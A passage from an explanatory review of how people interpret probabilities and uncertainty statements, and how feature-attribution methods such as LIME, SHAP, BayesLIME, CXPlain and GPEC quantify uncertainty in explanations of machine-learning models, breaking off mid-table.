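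People don't always prefer the simpler explanation. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports that, among 544 adults, this preference was strongest when one cause competed with two to explain two independent effects. It was modest when there was only one effect to explain, and in another arrangement of causes people favoured the complex explanation. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* describes research by Zemla and colleagues in which people judged everyday explanations with several causes to be better. The Dartmouth and Linda cases fit this pattern too, since their extra detail makes a richer story, while a second alien disease only adds another condition that has to be true.

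This makes the bias hard to correct with a general warning. Telling users that explanations are usually less probable than they seem would help with an elaborate story, but it could lead them to further underrate a complex explanation that they already underrate. Giving a probability for the particular explanation avoids this problem.

### Stating the probability outright

The rest of Lombrozo's final experiment is the best evidence in this group for reporting a number. Lombrozo showed these students the same 2-to-3 frequencies and again asked for the most satisfying explanation, but also told them how many aliens had each pair of diseases. The students could see that 50 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms and about 73 had both of the diseases that cause one symptom each. Only 17% chose the single disease, compared with 61% in the earlier experiment, where students had to work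 out the 73 themselves.

Poor arithmetic doesn't account for the earlier errors. In the experiment with 144 students, 69% solved a problem that required the same multiplication, and they were not significantly more likely than the others to choose the more probable explanation. Most students could have done the calculation but apparently didn't think to, or didn't trust the result. Their errors therefore only weakly support Miller's view, based partly on Lombrozo's experiments, that probabilities matter little in explanations.

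The added figures seem to have helped in their own right, rather than just by making participants think that Lombrozo wanted an answer based on probability. Asking for the most likely explanation makes that even clearer, yet 46% of the participants who were asked for it still answered wrongly. There is similar evidence from an earlier study by David Lagnado, which Lombrozo describes. None of its participants preferred the simpler explanation once Lagnado had told them that the complex one was more probable. But they were 20 graduate students in computer science, and each saw the problem with several sets of probabilities, which made the study's purpose easy to guess.

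Lombrozo's result also rests on small groups. The final experiment split 48 students between two versions, and the 61% comes from 18 people in a different experiment. The format also made the task easier, because the students saw counts for both rival explanations and only had to notice that 73 is more than 50. A reader who sees "60%" beside a single explanation of a model has no second number to compare it with, and the experiment doesn't test whether that format would work as well.

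### Explaining something makes people believe it

The students who watched the aliens in Lombrozo's experiment also estimated how common each disease had been. At odds of 1 to 2, those who had chosen the single disease estimated on average that 19% of aliens had it, compared with 8% among those who had chosen the pair. At 1 to 10, the averages were 29% and 10%. The true figure was always just under 7%. The gap at 1 to 10 was not statistically significant alone, but the two conditions together showed a clear effect. The gap did not appear at the odds where the single disease was a reasonable choice. Lombrozo interprets this to mean that students settled on the simple explanation first and then remembered the evidence as more favourable to it.

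A larger literature finds that explaining a claim raises belief in it. Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, cite studies from the 1970s onwards, including Derek Koehler's 1991 review, which links explaining an event with greater confidence that it will happen. In one line of experiments, people had to explain why risk-takers would make better firefighters. Afterwards they believed in the connection more strongly than they had before, and more strongly than people who had not explained it.

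For a model, the claim is the prediction. An explanation of why a patient has heart disease may therefore make a doctor more confident in the diagnosis, even if the explanation is unfaithful to the model. Reporting low confidence in the explanation might not undo this effect, because the doctor has become more confident in the prediction. A doctor could accept that the stated reasons are only 60% likely to be the model's real ones and, because those reasons make medical sense, still feel surer that the patient is ill.

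In most of the older experiments, people came up with the explanation themselves. Tešić and Hahn, at Birkbeck, University of London, studied how much the explainer's reliability matters when the explanation comes from someone else. The first of their five experiments confirmed that a real-world explanation changes how confident people are in the claim it explains. In the next two, being given an explanation also changed how reliable people thought the explainer was, and this change accounted for part of the explanation's effect on their confidence in the claim.

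In the last two experiments, Tešić and Hahn set the explainer's reliability themselves. Both the explainer's reliability and the presence of an explanation affected confidence in the claim. In the fifth experiment, the explanation made significantly more difference when the explainer was unreliable than when it was reliable. This may be because people already believe a reliable source without hearing its reasons, so the reasons add less.

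This is a problem for AI systems that people have good reason to doubt, because their explanations could raise belief the most. People in these experiments took account of information about the source, so they might also take account of a stated confidence in an explanation. But knowing that a source was poor didn't cancel the effect of its explanation. If a system prints "30% likely to be right" under a persuasive explanation, users may still be more convinced than if it had given no explanation.

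### The dispute over listing separate probabilities

Karmarkar and Kupor, in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, found that listing a probability for every possible cause of an outcome can make people think the outcome is less likely. In their first experiment, 390 people read that everyone has a 58% chance of getting a flea bite that causes a new bacterial infection. One group read that a single kind of flea was responsible for the whole 58%. A second group read the names of seven kinds of flea that could transmit the infection. A third group saw the same seven names with a probability for each, such as 8%, adding up to 58%. Everyone then marked how likely people were to get the infection, on a slider from "not likely at all" to "extremely likely".

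The chance of infection was the same for all three groups, but those who saw the seven small probabilities judged it lower. Seeing the names without numbers did not lower people's estimates. Earlier research found that merely listing the ways something can happen tends to make it seem more likely. Karmarkar and Kupor report the unlikelihood effect across seven main experiments and six supplementary ones, for good outcomes as well as bad. They think that each small probability prompts thoughts about why the outcome might not happen, and that people combine these thoughts by something like averaging when they should be adding.

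Other psychologists reanalysed the data and proposed a more mundane cause: a minority of people lost track of the total or did the wrong calculation with the listed numbers. In the flea experiment, most people who saw the list correctly put the slider near 58, but a small group put it very low. Averaging the seven numbers instead of adding them would give about 8%. The list had a strong effect on about the lowest fifth of the answers and almost none on the rest. Nearly all the other experiments also showed a much larger effect among the low answers than among the high ones.

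The critics repeated the flea experiment with 192 people and asked them to explain their answers. Of those who saw only the total, 84% mentioned the 58%, compared with 61% of those who saw the list. Among people who mentioned it, the list made no detectable difference to their answers. Participants might have made up their reasons afterwards, so the critics also ran separate experiments, with about 400 people each, in which they helped some people understand the numbers. Without help, the list lowered the average answer by 0.70 standard deviations. A pie chart of the probabilities reduced the effect to 0.23, and first solving an addition problem about car ownership in an imaginary town eliminated it.

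The help was less effective in other scenarios. In one about vitamin deficiency, the list gave 21 small probabilities, and no participants were told that they totalled 96%. A pie chart reduced the effect there from 1.39 standard deviations to 0.87. In another scenario, which listed only two causes (46% and 40%) and stated their total of 86%, practice at addition reduced the effect from 0.85 standard deviations to 0.37. The critics accept that the effect is real and that misunderstanding may not fully explain it, but their evidence shows that an average shift can come largely from a few people who make large errors while most read the numbers correctly.

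The risk is greatest when a system lists several candidate explanations. Suppose the hospital's software listed five scan faults that never occur together, each with a 15% chance of having caused the false alarm. The chance that one of them caused it would be 75%, but some technicians might conclude that a fault was unlikely and start looking for a problem with the model. Showing the 75% as well would probably help, though the flea experiment suggests that it wouldn't be enough for everyone. The risk doesn't arise in the same way with a single explanation, because there are no probabilities to add up.

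### From stories to models

In the Linda, alien and flea problems, people did not judge explanations of models, so applying the results to models takes some inference. The Linda results depend on what people already believe about feminists and bank tellers. People also have beliefs about models. They expect a heart-disease model to rely on age and chest pain, so an explanation that includes these features will fit their expectations better than one that includes the make of the scanner. If people judge explanations of models by resemblance too, they will overrate the probability of plausible explanations, including unfaithful ones.

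The alien experiments suggest that people will still prefer simple explanations when the subject is unfamiliar. Lombrozo invented the diseases and half the symptoms so that students couldn't draw on medical knowledge, and most still favoured a single cause. Users who know nothing about how a model works may likewise overestimate the probability of an explanation that names one deciding factor. A model with millions of learned numbers can easily combine many small influences, so the bias could mislead people more here than in everyday life.

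The count of 73 aliens with both diseases was correct because Lombrozo had made up the planet, but an explanation confidence for a real model is an estimate whose accuracy depends on an imperfect test of faithfulness. Students who saw the count mostly followed it, even when it went against their preference for a simple explanation. If users follow explanation confidence as readily, a badly calibrated figure could lead them to reject a correct explanation they would otherwise have accepted.

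## Experiments on words, percentages and frequencies as ways to state a probability

A system that reports explanation confidence could write "likely", "87%" or "540 out of 620". Researchers in risk, health, climate and weather communication have compared these formats in experiments where people read forecasts, test results and official statistics. The experiments did not involve AI, but people reading an explanation's confidence also have to judge from a word or a number how likely something is.

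### What people understand by "likely"

Two people can read the word "likely" as very different probabilities. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of one reader who takes it to mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%. Earlier reviews suggest that each person interprets such words fairly consistently, though some studies dispute this.

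Professionals also disagree about what "likely" means. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study in Scotland, 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took it to mean a chance of 50% or less. One thought "triggering is likely" meant that 8 slopes out of 100 would avalanche. Among people who use the forecasts, interpretations of "likely" ranged from below 10% to 100%. The low answers may be reasonable, because even a 10% chance can seem high for an avalanche. "Likely" could be ambiguous in the same way when it describes whether an explanation is right. A developer who knows that most of a tool's explanations are wrong might call an explanation "likely" to be right if it has a 30% chance.

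Many organisations publish tables that give each probability word a numerical range, but the tables differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 60–90% for NATO.

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understand the climate panel's words as the panel intends. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) report in *Verbal probabilities* that participants read eight sentences from the panel's reports, such as one saying that heat waves will "very likely" become more frequent, and translated the words into numbers. Their answers matched the intended meaning 27% of the time when they had a link to the panel's table, which they opened only about one time in eight, and 40% of the time when the range appeared in brackets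 after the word. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* adds that readers underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones.

The panel's scale may have been part of the problem, because its range for "likely" includes everything that counts as "very likely". Wintle and colleagues therefore tested 924 people on a scale without overlaps, which US intelligence agencies use. They measured the overlap between the range each reader had in mind and the official range. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% with the official range in brackets. Neither a link to the table nor a pop-up over the word helped substantially. People seem to need the range in the sentence itself, and even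 then many don't fully adopt it.

### Words that imply a recommendation

Probability words also draw attention to either the event happening or it not happening. "There is some chance he will come" and "it is doubtful he will come" both convey a low probability, but the first encourages the host to set a place for him. Numbers have a weaker effect, and even a low number tends to draw attention to the event happening.

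Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, tested how stating a probability in words or numbers affects a forecaster's credibility, in two experiments with 258 and 601 people. A financial adviser said that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially, or that it had about a 20% chance of doing so (25% in the second experiment). Participants imagined that they had followed the forecast and not bought the stock. They found the adviser less credible after "unlikely" than after the number if the stock then rose, but more credible if it fell. For high probabilities, it made no difference whether the adviser said "likely" or gave a percentage.

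In the second experiment, people rated the low-probability verbal forecast as clearer about what to do than about the probability, and the low-probability numerical forecast as clearer about the probability than about what to do. When Collins and Mandel asked what percentage the words meant, the average answers were 48% for "unlikely" and 63% for "likely", only 15 points apart even though the words have opposite meanings.

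For explanations, the difference matters most when confidence is low. If the screen had described the scanner mark as an "unlikely" cause, the hospital technician might have been discouraged from taking a minute to erase it. If it had shown "23%", the technician could have weighed the chance against the effort. Some language models use hedging words like "unlikely" when explaining their own behavior, so their phrasing could steer users in the same way.

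Collins and Mandel's results also suggest that users are poor judges of whether a system is calibrated. Once the researchers controlled for whether the implied recommendation had turned out well, the forecast's numerical accuracy was almost unrelated to how credible participants found the adviser.

### Natural frequencies

A percentage avoids the vagueness of words, but people still struggle when they have to combine several percentages. This led the physicians in David Eddy's study to ignore the base rate of breast cancer. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) argues that the percentage format causes much of the difficulty.

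They imagine a doctor with no books or statistics who has seen 1,000 people. Of these, 8 had both a certain disease and its symptom, and 95 had the symptom alone, the same counts as in Eddy's problem. To judge a new patient with the symptom, the doctor only has to divide 8 by 8 + 95. A student with the same facts as percentages (a 1% base rate, an 80% chance of the symptom with the disease and 9.6% without it) has to calculate

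(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096)

Counts like the doctor's are called natural frequencies. They come from dividing a single group into smaller ones, so they already reflect how common the disease is. Turning each percentage into a separate fraction, such as "80 out of 100 sick people" and "10 out of 100 healthy people", loses this advantage. Both fractions use a group of 100, so they don't show how common the disease is, and the reader has to account for the base rate separately.

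The same method works for explanations. Suppose 600 of 1,000 explanations are faithful, and an automatic check passes 90% of the faithful ones and 20% of the others. Then 540 faithful and 80 unfaithful explanations pass, so 540 of the 620 that pass, or 87%, are faithful. The second column below shows the same check applied to a worse explanation method.

| Out of 1,000 explanations | 600 are faithful | 100 are faithful |
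|---|---|---|
| Faithful and pass the check | 540 | 90 |
| Unfaithful and pass the check | 80 | 180 |
| All that pass | 620 | 270 |
| Share of passing explanations that are faithful | 87% | 33% |

A reader who mistakes the check's 90% for the chance that a passing explanation is faithful is nearly right about the first method but badly wrong about the second.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested natural frequencies on 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem. The students worked on 15 problems and wrote down their reasoning. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the written work showed a valid method. Students answered correctly 16% of the time when the problems used percentages and 46% of the time when they used natural frequencies. When the problems gave only the two figures needed for the final division, students answered correctly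 28% of the time with percentages and 50% with natural frequencies.

Later experiments have confirmed that natural frequencies help, though the average gain is smaller. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, combined 90 effects from 30 papers. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, report that people in this meta-analysis solved, on average, about 4% of problems stated in percentages and 24% of those stated in natural frequencies. Visual aids raised these figures to 26% and 47%.

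Natural frequencies help people with professional training too. Medical students in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* got 7% of answers right with percentages and 45% with frequencies. Managers in *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* got 20% right with percentages and 39% with frequencies.

Researchers disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage think human minds evolved to learn from counts of events. Others think counts make it obvious which group is part of which. If so, percentages should work nearly as well when the display makes the groups clear, and Fenwick and colleagues describe some support for this. Advanced medical students who saw diagrams of all the groups solved 70–73% of the problems stated in percentages and 80% of those stated in natural frequencies. But these students had relevant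 training, and the diagrams already contained the values they needed.

Many people still get Bayesian problems wrong when the numbers are given as natural frequencies. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many participants converted the counts back into probabilities, which made the calculation harder. Users also may not notice which format they understand better. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost nobody interpreted the results correctly from percentages and almost 30% did so from frequencies, yet people rated the two formats about equally useful. Asking users which display they like is therefore a poor way to choose one.

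Frequencies can also work less well than percentages. Fenwick and colleagues describe a study by Stegmüller and colleagues that tested how well people understand the chance of two things both being true, such as a woman having cancer and testing positive. In three of the five displays tested, people answered correctly more often with percentages than with frequencies, because the percentages stated this chance directly, while the frequency versions required people to find and combine two counts. The chance that a prediction is right and its explanation is faithful is also of this kind, so a system that reports it might do better with a percentage.

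### Ranges and trust

The confidence reported for an explanation is an estimate. If engineers tested 100 explanations and found 60 faithful, the usual 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 50% to 70%. A developer might hesitate to show users that range, fearing they would stop trusting the number or the system.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this fear in five experiments. In the first, some of the 1,122 participants read that the United Kingdom had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Across the first four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the sentence lowered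 it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people behind the number, while the sentence reduced it by 0.21.

In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a figure of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain but had no detectable effect on trust in it or in the statisticians. The word "estimated" is a poor substitute for a range, because on its own it did not make numbers seem significantly less certain in any of the experiments that tested it.

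Readers may notice that a range exists without paying much attention to its width. Van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, but this did not clearly change how uncertain people thought the figure was. People may not have known what counts as a wide range for unemployment. A range on a scale from 0% to 100% might be easier to judge, but the experiment does not show whether it is.

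*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70–80 who catch COVID-19 need hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10% to 34%. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.26 for a vague sentence. The range did not significantly reduce trust in the source.

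*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 28 studies, also found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the studies showed no effect. Most of the studies used invented communicators, which makes it harder to know how people would react to a source they already rely on.

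There are exceptions. In two trials described in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, adding a margin of error to a plain-language summary made the information seem less trustworthy to Norwegians. The drop among Americans was much smaller and not statistically significant. People's existing beliefs may also matter, although Van der Bles and colleagues found that attitudes to immigration did not change how people responded to uncertainty about migration figures. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, expected stated uncertainty to reduce trust most when the evidence agreed with what people already believed. If that holds for explanations of models, stating a range would lower trust most in explanations that seem plausible, which people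 are most likely to accept without checking.

A small loss of trust in a number isn't necessarily bad, since people should rely on it less once they learn that it is uncertain. Trust ratings also don't measure whether people then make better decisions.

### Decisions with weather forecasts

*Uncertain About Uncertainty* describes a weather experiment in which participants had a virtual budget and decided each night whether to pay for salt on the roads. If they didn't salt and the roads froze, they lost money. Some saw only a single forecast of the night's lowest temperature, and others saw the probability that it would fall below freezing. Those who saw the probability made more accurate decisions and trusted the forecast more.

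The probability of freezing would help in deciding whether to salt a road. If salting costs $1,000 and a frozen road costs $5,000, it pays to salt whenever the chance of freezing is above 20%. You can't tell from a forecast low of 34°F whether the chance is above 20%.

The salting task requires much less of people than the medical problems do. They see the final probability of the event that matters and compare it with what is at stake. A user would normally use explanation confidence in the same way, so the salting result is more relevant to a displayed percentage than the 4% success rate on problems that require Bayes' theorem. But players can find out each time whether the road froze, while users seldom find out whether an explanation was faithful and so have little chance to learn how far to trust the number.

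### Numeracy and the choice of format

Numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, affects how much people gain from a better format. When Gretchen Chapman and Jingjing Liu tested 342 college students, natural frequencies helped mainly those with high numeracy. Fenwick and colleagues describe work by Johnson and Tubau in which people with low numeracy succeeded only when both the wording and the numbers were as clear as possible. Switching from percentages to counts may therefore be least useful to people with low numeracy, who need the most help.

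Pictures can help some of these people. Fenwick and colleagues report that most fourth-grade children, and most children with dyscalculia (a learning difficulty with numbers), found the exact answer when they saw natural frequencies as rows of icons. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, the share of correct answers was 60% with a tree diagram showing counts, 42% with counts in text and 6% with percentages in text.

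People who use a system often, such as auditors, can be trained. In one study that Fenwick and colleagues review, medical students took a one-hour class and were tested on problems two months later. Of those taught to turn percentages into natural frequencies, 47% succeeded, compared with 16% of those taught the formula. Almost none could solve such problems before the class. In another study, students who already knew the formula often did as well or better when they kept using it.

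When readers only need to understand a single probability, the evidence favours giving a number, or a word with its range beside it. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, adding the range doubled the overlap between readers' interpretations and the intended meaning. When readers have to combine probabilities, counts and pictures help most, but about half of people still get the wrong answer with both. A system should therefore do the calculation itself and use the counts to show what the result refers to. For the check in the example, the label could read "87%: of 620 explanations that passed this check, 540 were faithful."

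## Computational tests of uncertainty in feature attributions

For feature attributions, researchers have mostly computed a range for each feature's score, such as 0.14 to 0.46 for age, rather than a probability that the explanation is faithful, such as 87%. Tests show that some of these ranges work as intended. But they usually describe how much the scores would change if the method were rerun with different random choices, not whether the scores are faithful.

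### How LIME and SHAP explain a prediction

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, approximates a complicated model with a simple linear one near the case of interest. It works in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, called perturbations, by switching features off at random.
2. Run the model on each copy and record its output.
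3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from which features are still on. Its coefficients are the feature scores.

The fit looks for the scores φ that minimise

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − φᵀz)²

Here f(z) is the model's output for perturbation z, π(z) is the weight of that perturbation, and φᵀz is the linear model's output.

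Two runs can disagree because they draw different perturbations. Suppose a heart-disease model gives a patient these probabilities:

| Age | Chest pain | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 0.9 |
| kept | removed | 0.8 |
| removed | kept | 0.7 |
| removed | removed | 0.3 |

If one run draws the first, second and fourth rows, a linear model with a constant term fits them exactly and gives age a score of 0.5 and chest pain 0.1. If another run draws the first, third and fourth rows, the scores are 0.2 for age and 0.4 for chest pain, which reverses their order. Real runs differ for the same reason, but usually by less because they use far more perturbations.

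SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, scores each feature by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. The Shapley value is the average change in the output when the feature is added, taken over all the orders in which the features could be added. In the table, chest pain adds 0.4 if it is added first and 0.1 if it is added after age, so its score is 0.25. Age gets 0.35, and the two scores add up to the full rise in the output from 0.3 to 0.9.

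The number of combinations doubles with each extra feature, so a common version, KernelSHAP, estimates the scores from a sample. It uses the same regression as LIME with different weights. If a perturbation keeps k of d features, its weight is

(d − 1) / (C(d, k) × k × (d − k))

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. With four features, a perturbation that keeps one or three of them has a weight of 0.25, and one that keeps two has a weight of 0.125. Because KernelSHAP also samples at random, its runs can disagree too.

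### A credible interval for each score

In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) describe a criminal defendant whose LIME scores from 100 perturbations contradicted those from 2,000. They built BayesLIME and BayesSHAP to show how uncertain such scores are. Both replace the ordinary fit with Bayesian regression, which starts from a prior distribution over the scores and updates it with each perturbation.

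The regression assumes that each output equals the linear model's output plus a random error with variance σ²/π(z), so perturbations far from the original can miss by more. The prior for the scores is centred on zero. For a given σ², the posterior distribution of the scores is

φ ~ Normal(φ̂, σ²V), where V = (ZᵀWZ + I)⁻¹ and φ̂ = VZᵀWy

Z has one row for each perturbation, W holds the weights, y holds the model's outputs and I is the identity matrix. The centre, φ̂, is the set of scores LIME or KernelSHAP would give. The new part is V, which shrinks as the number of perturbations grows. BayesLIME also estimates σ², then draws many samples from the posterior to find a 95% credible interval for each score.

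If each feature stays on half the time, the standard deviation of a score is roughly

√(4s² / (π̄ × N))

where s² is the average weighted squared error of the linear fit, π̄ is the average weight and N is the number of perturbations. Suppose a run with 50 perturbations has s² = 0.04 and π̄ = 0.5. The standard deviation is then 0.08, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 times as far, or 0.16, on each side of the estimate.

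| Feature | Score | 95% interval, 50 perturbations | 95% interval, 492 perturbations, if the score stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | +0.30 | 0.14 to 0.46 | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| Chest pain | +0.20 | 0.04 to 0.36 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| Normal blood pressure | −0.10 | −0.26 to 0.06 | −0.15 to −0.05 |

With 50 perturbations, the interval for normal blood pressure includes zero, so it is unclear whether this feature lowers or raises the predicted risk. If the regression's assumptions hold, the true score has an 89% chance of being negative.

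Slack and colleagues rearrange the same formula to work out how many more perturbations a run needs. After S perturbations, the number still to come is

G = 4s² / (π̄ × (W/1.96)²) − S

They call W the width of the interval, but in the formula it is the distance from the score to either end. Reducing that distance to 0.05 in the example takes 492 perturbations in total, or 442 more. Halving it again would take about four times as many in total.

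They tested this rule on images of the handwritten digit 4, starting with 200 perturbations. The number needed ranged from 200 to 20,000, depending on the image and the precision they asked for, and the intervals were close to the requested size. A fixed number of perturbations would therefore be more than some images need and far too few for others.

Slack and colleagues tested the 95% intervals by computing them from 100 perturbations and checking how often they contained the score from a run with 10,000. Across 13 sets of cases, drawn from criminal records, credit applications, photographs and handwritten digits, BayesLIME's intervals contained that score 91–97% of the time and BayesSHAP's 88–98%, where the ideal is 95%. The intervals were poorly calibrated when the researchers used strong priors.

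### Why a narrow interval can surround an unfaithful score

In that test, the "true" score was the same method's result after a longer run. Good coverage therefore means that a short run gives a fair estimate of what a long run would produce, but not that either run describes the model correctly.

In the four-row table, chest pain adds either 0.1 or 0.4 to the output. With unlimited, equally weighted perturbations, LIME would estimate this effect as 0.25 and BayesLIME would put an extremely narrow interval around it, although chest pain never changes the output by 0.25. The problem is worse for a model that predicts disease when exactly one of two features is present. The best linear fit gives both features a score of zero, and extra perturbations only narrow BayesLIME's intervals around those zeros, even though the prediction depends entirely on these two features.

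Slack and colleagues draw the same distinction in their analysis. As the number of perturbations grows, the uncertainty of the scores falls to zero, but the uncertainty of the error term converges to the linear model's error in approximating the model being explained. They acknowledge that their methods, like LIME and SHAP, may not capture highly non-linear behaviour.

They do offer a measure of this misfit, the posterior probability density of a zero error, which is higher when the linear model fits well. But a density isn't a probability, so a system couldn't show it to users as "60% likely to be right". They used the measure to choose explanations of digit images, hid the regions each explanation marked as important, and asked 31 people to name the digit. People were wrong 30.7% of the time, compared with 25.7% for LIME explanations chosen by a standard measure of fit. The explanations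 had evidently marked regions that people need to recognise a digit. This is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness, because the model may rely on other regions.

### Training data, decision boundaries and noise

Some uncertainty does not depend on how many perturbations a method draws. In *CXPlain* (2019), Patrick Schwab and Walter Karlen train a second model to produce the feature scores. For each training example, the second model learns how much the original model's error falls when a feature is added. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), preparing these training targets takes N × (D + 1) runs of the original model for N examples with D features. A thousand patients with ten features would need 11,000 runs.

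CXPlain gets its intervals by bootstrapping. It draws a new training set of the same size from the original one, with repeats allowed, trains an explainer on it, and does this many times. It reports the median of the explainers' scores, with the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval. A wide interval means that the score depends heavily on which examples the explainer was trained on. But all the explainers are trained on the same kind of target, so their scores can be close together and still be wrong about the model. Schwab and Karlen compared the uncertainty with the effect of masking features, which comes closer to testing faithfulness than a comparison with a longer run does.

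*Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* (Hill, Masoomi and colleagues, 2022) considers two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium levels and the same prediction. Cholesterol is the top feature in one patient's explanation, and sodium is the top feature in the other's. This can happen when the model's decision boundary, which separates predictions of disease from predictions of health, twists sharply near the two patients. A doctor who generalised from either explanation would be misled, even if the method had computed it precisely.

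Their method, GPEC, predicts a new case's explanation from those of other cases and reports how uncertain that prediction is. It gives less weight to another case when the decision boundary between the two is complicated. The similarity between two points on the boundary is exp(−λd), where d is the distance between them along the boundary and λ is a setting. With λ = 1, a direct path of length 1 gives a similarity of 0.37, while a winding path of length 3 gives 0.05. For cases away from the boundary, GPEC averages this similarity over nearby boundary points.

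If only one other explanation is available, the uncertainty comes to

1 − k² / (1 + v)

where k is the similarity between the two cases and v is the noise in the known explanation. With no noise, a similarity of 0.9 gives an uncertainty of 0.19 and a similarity of 0.3 gives 0.91. If the known explanation has a noise of 0.5, the 0.19 rises to 0.46. GPEC can take v from BayesLIME, BayesSHAP or CXPlain, so it adds the effect of the boundary to the uncertainty that those methods already measure.

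Hill and colleagues tested whether uncertainty estimates fall as they make a model simpler. On a German credit dataset, GPEC's average uncertainty fell from 2.67 to 0.25, while BayesSHAP's stayed at about 0.02. BayesLIME, BayesSHAP and CXPlain also gave nearly uniform estimates across the maps of cases they drew, even around complicated boundaries. The contrast was weaker for images, where the BayesLIME and BayesSHAP estimates also fell on handwritten digits and the GPEC estimates barely changed on a set of small photographs.

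This test shows that GPEC responds to complexity, as it was designed to, but not that explanations with high uncertainty are more often wrong. Near a twisted boundary, an explanation may correctly describe how the model handles one patient but not apply to a very similar patient. A high GPEC value is therefore best read as a warning against extending the explanation to other patients, even similar ones.

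Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, studied what happens to an explanation when the model's input or its parameters are slightly off, as when a blood test has measurement error. They estimated the effect in two ways. The first adds random noise many times, recomputes the explanation and measures how much the scores spread. The other is a formula based on how fast each score changes with each input:

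Var(scores) ≈ σ² × J × Jᵀ

J holds the rates of change and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If a score rises by 2 for each unit of a single input, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives the score a standard deviation of 0.2.

One study compared simulated estimates of uncertainty with estimates from a formula for five attribution methods, using handwritten digits and data on cars' fuel consumption. When the noise was in the parameters of the model's final layer, the two estimates agreed for every method. When the noise was in the input, the only method for which they always agreed was occlusion, which hides part of the input and measures the change in output.

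The other four methods rely on gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with each input. On the car data, two of them showed no uncertainty when the noise was small, probably because the network consisted of linear pieces and the gradient is constant within each piece. On the digits, the scores from all four kept varying by about the same amount however small the noise became, although according to the formula the variation should have shrunk towards zero. The variation in LIME and KernelSHAP scores also levelled off, because these methods themselves sample at random.

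Chiaburu and colleagues suggest that a large gap between the two estimates may be a sign that an explanation method is unreliable. Agreement is weaker evidence that the method is reliable, since it only confirms that the formula predicts the spread. The result also depends on the assumed amount of noise, so a hospital would need to know how accurate its measurements are before reporting this uncertainty.

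### Choosing perturbations that narrow the interval faster

Each perturbation requires another run of the model, so later work has tried to get more information from fewer of them. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, list four reasons why explanations like LIME's are uncertain: too few perturbations, random sampling, the misfit of the linear model and noise in the model's outputs. Their method, EAGLE, uses the same Bayesian regression as BayesLIME but picks the perturbations that should reduce its uncertainty the most. It chooses the candidates with the highest values of

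π(z) × zᵀVz

The first factor is large when the perturbation is close to the original input, and the second is large when the perturbation would help to pin down scores that are still uncertain. BayesLIME's focused sampling also uses uncertainty to choose perturbations, but it ignores closeness. Suppose one candidate has an uncertainty of 0.5 and a closeness of 0.2, and another has an uncertainty of 0.3 and a closeness of 0.8. Focused sampling favours the first candidate. EAGLE favours the second, because it multiplies the two factors and gets 0.24 for the second candidate and 0.10 for the first.

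Chugh and colleagues explained 50 cases from each of six datasets several times and compared the five top-ranked features between runs. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists that share four of their five features score 4/6, or 0.67.

| Dataset | LIME | BayesLIME | EAGLE | Best other method |
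|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal records (COMPAS) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| German credit | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
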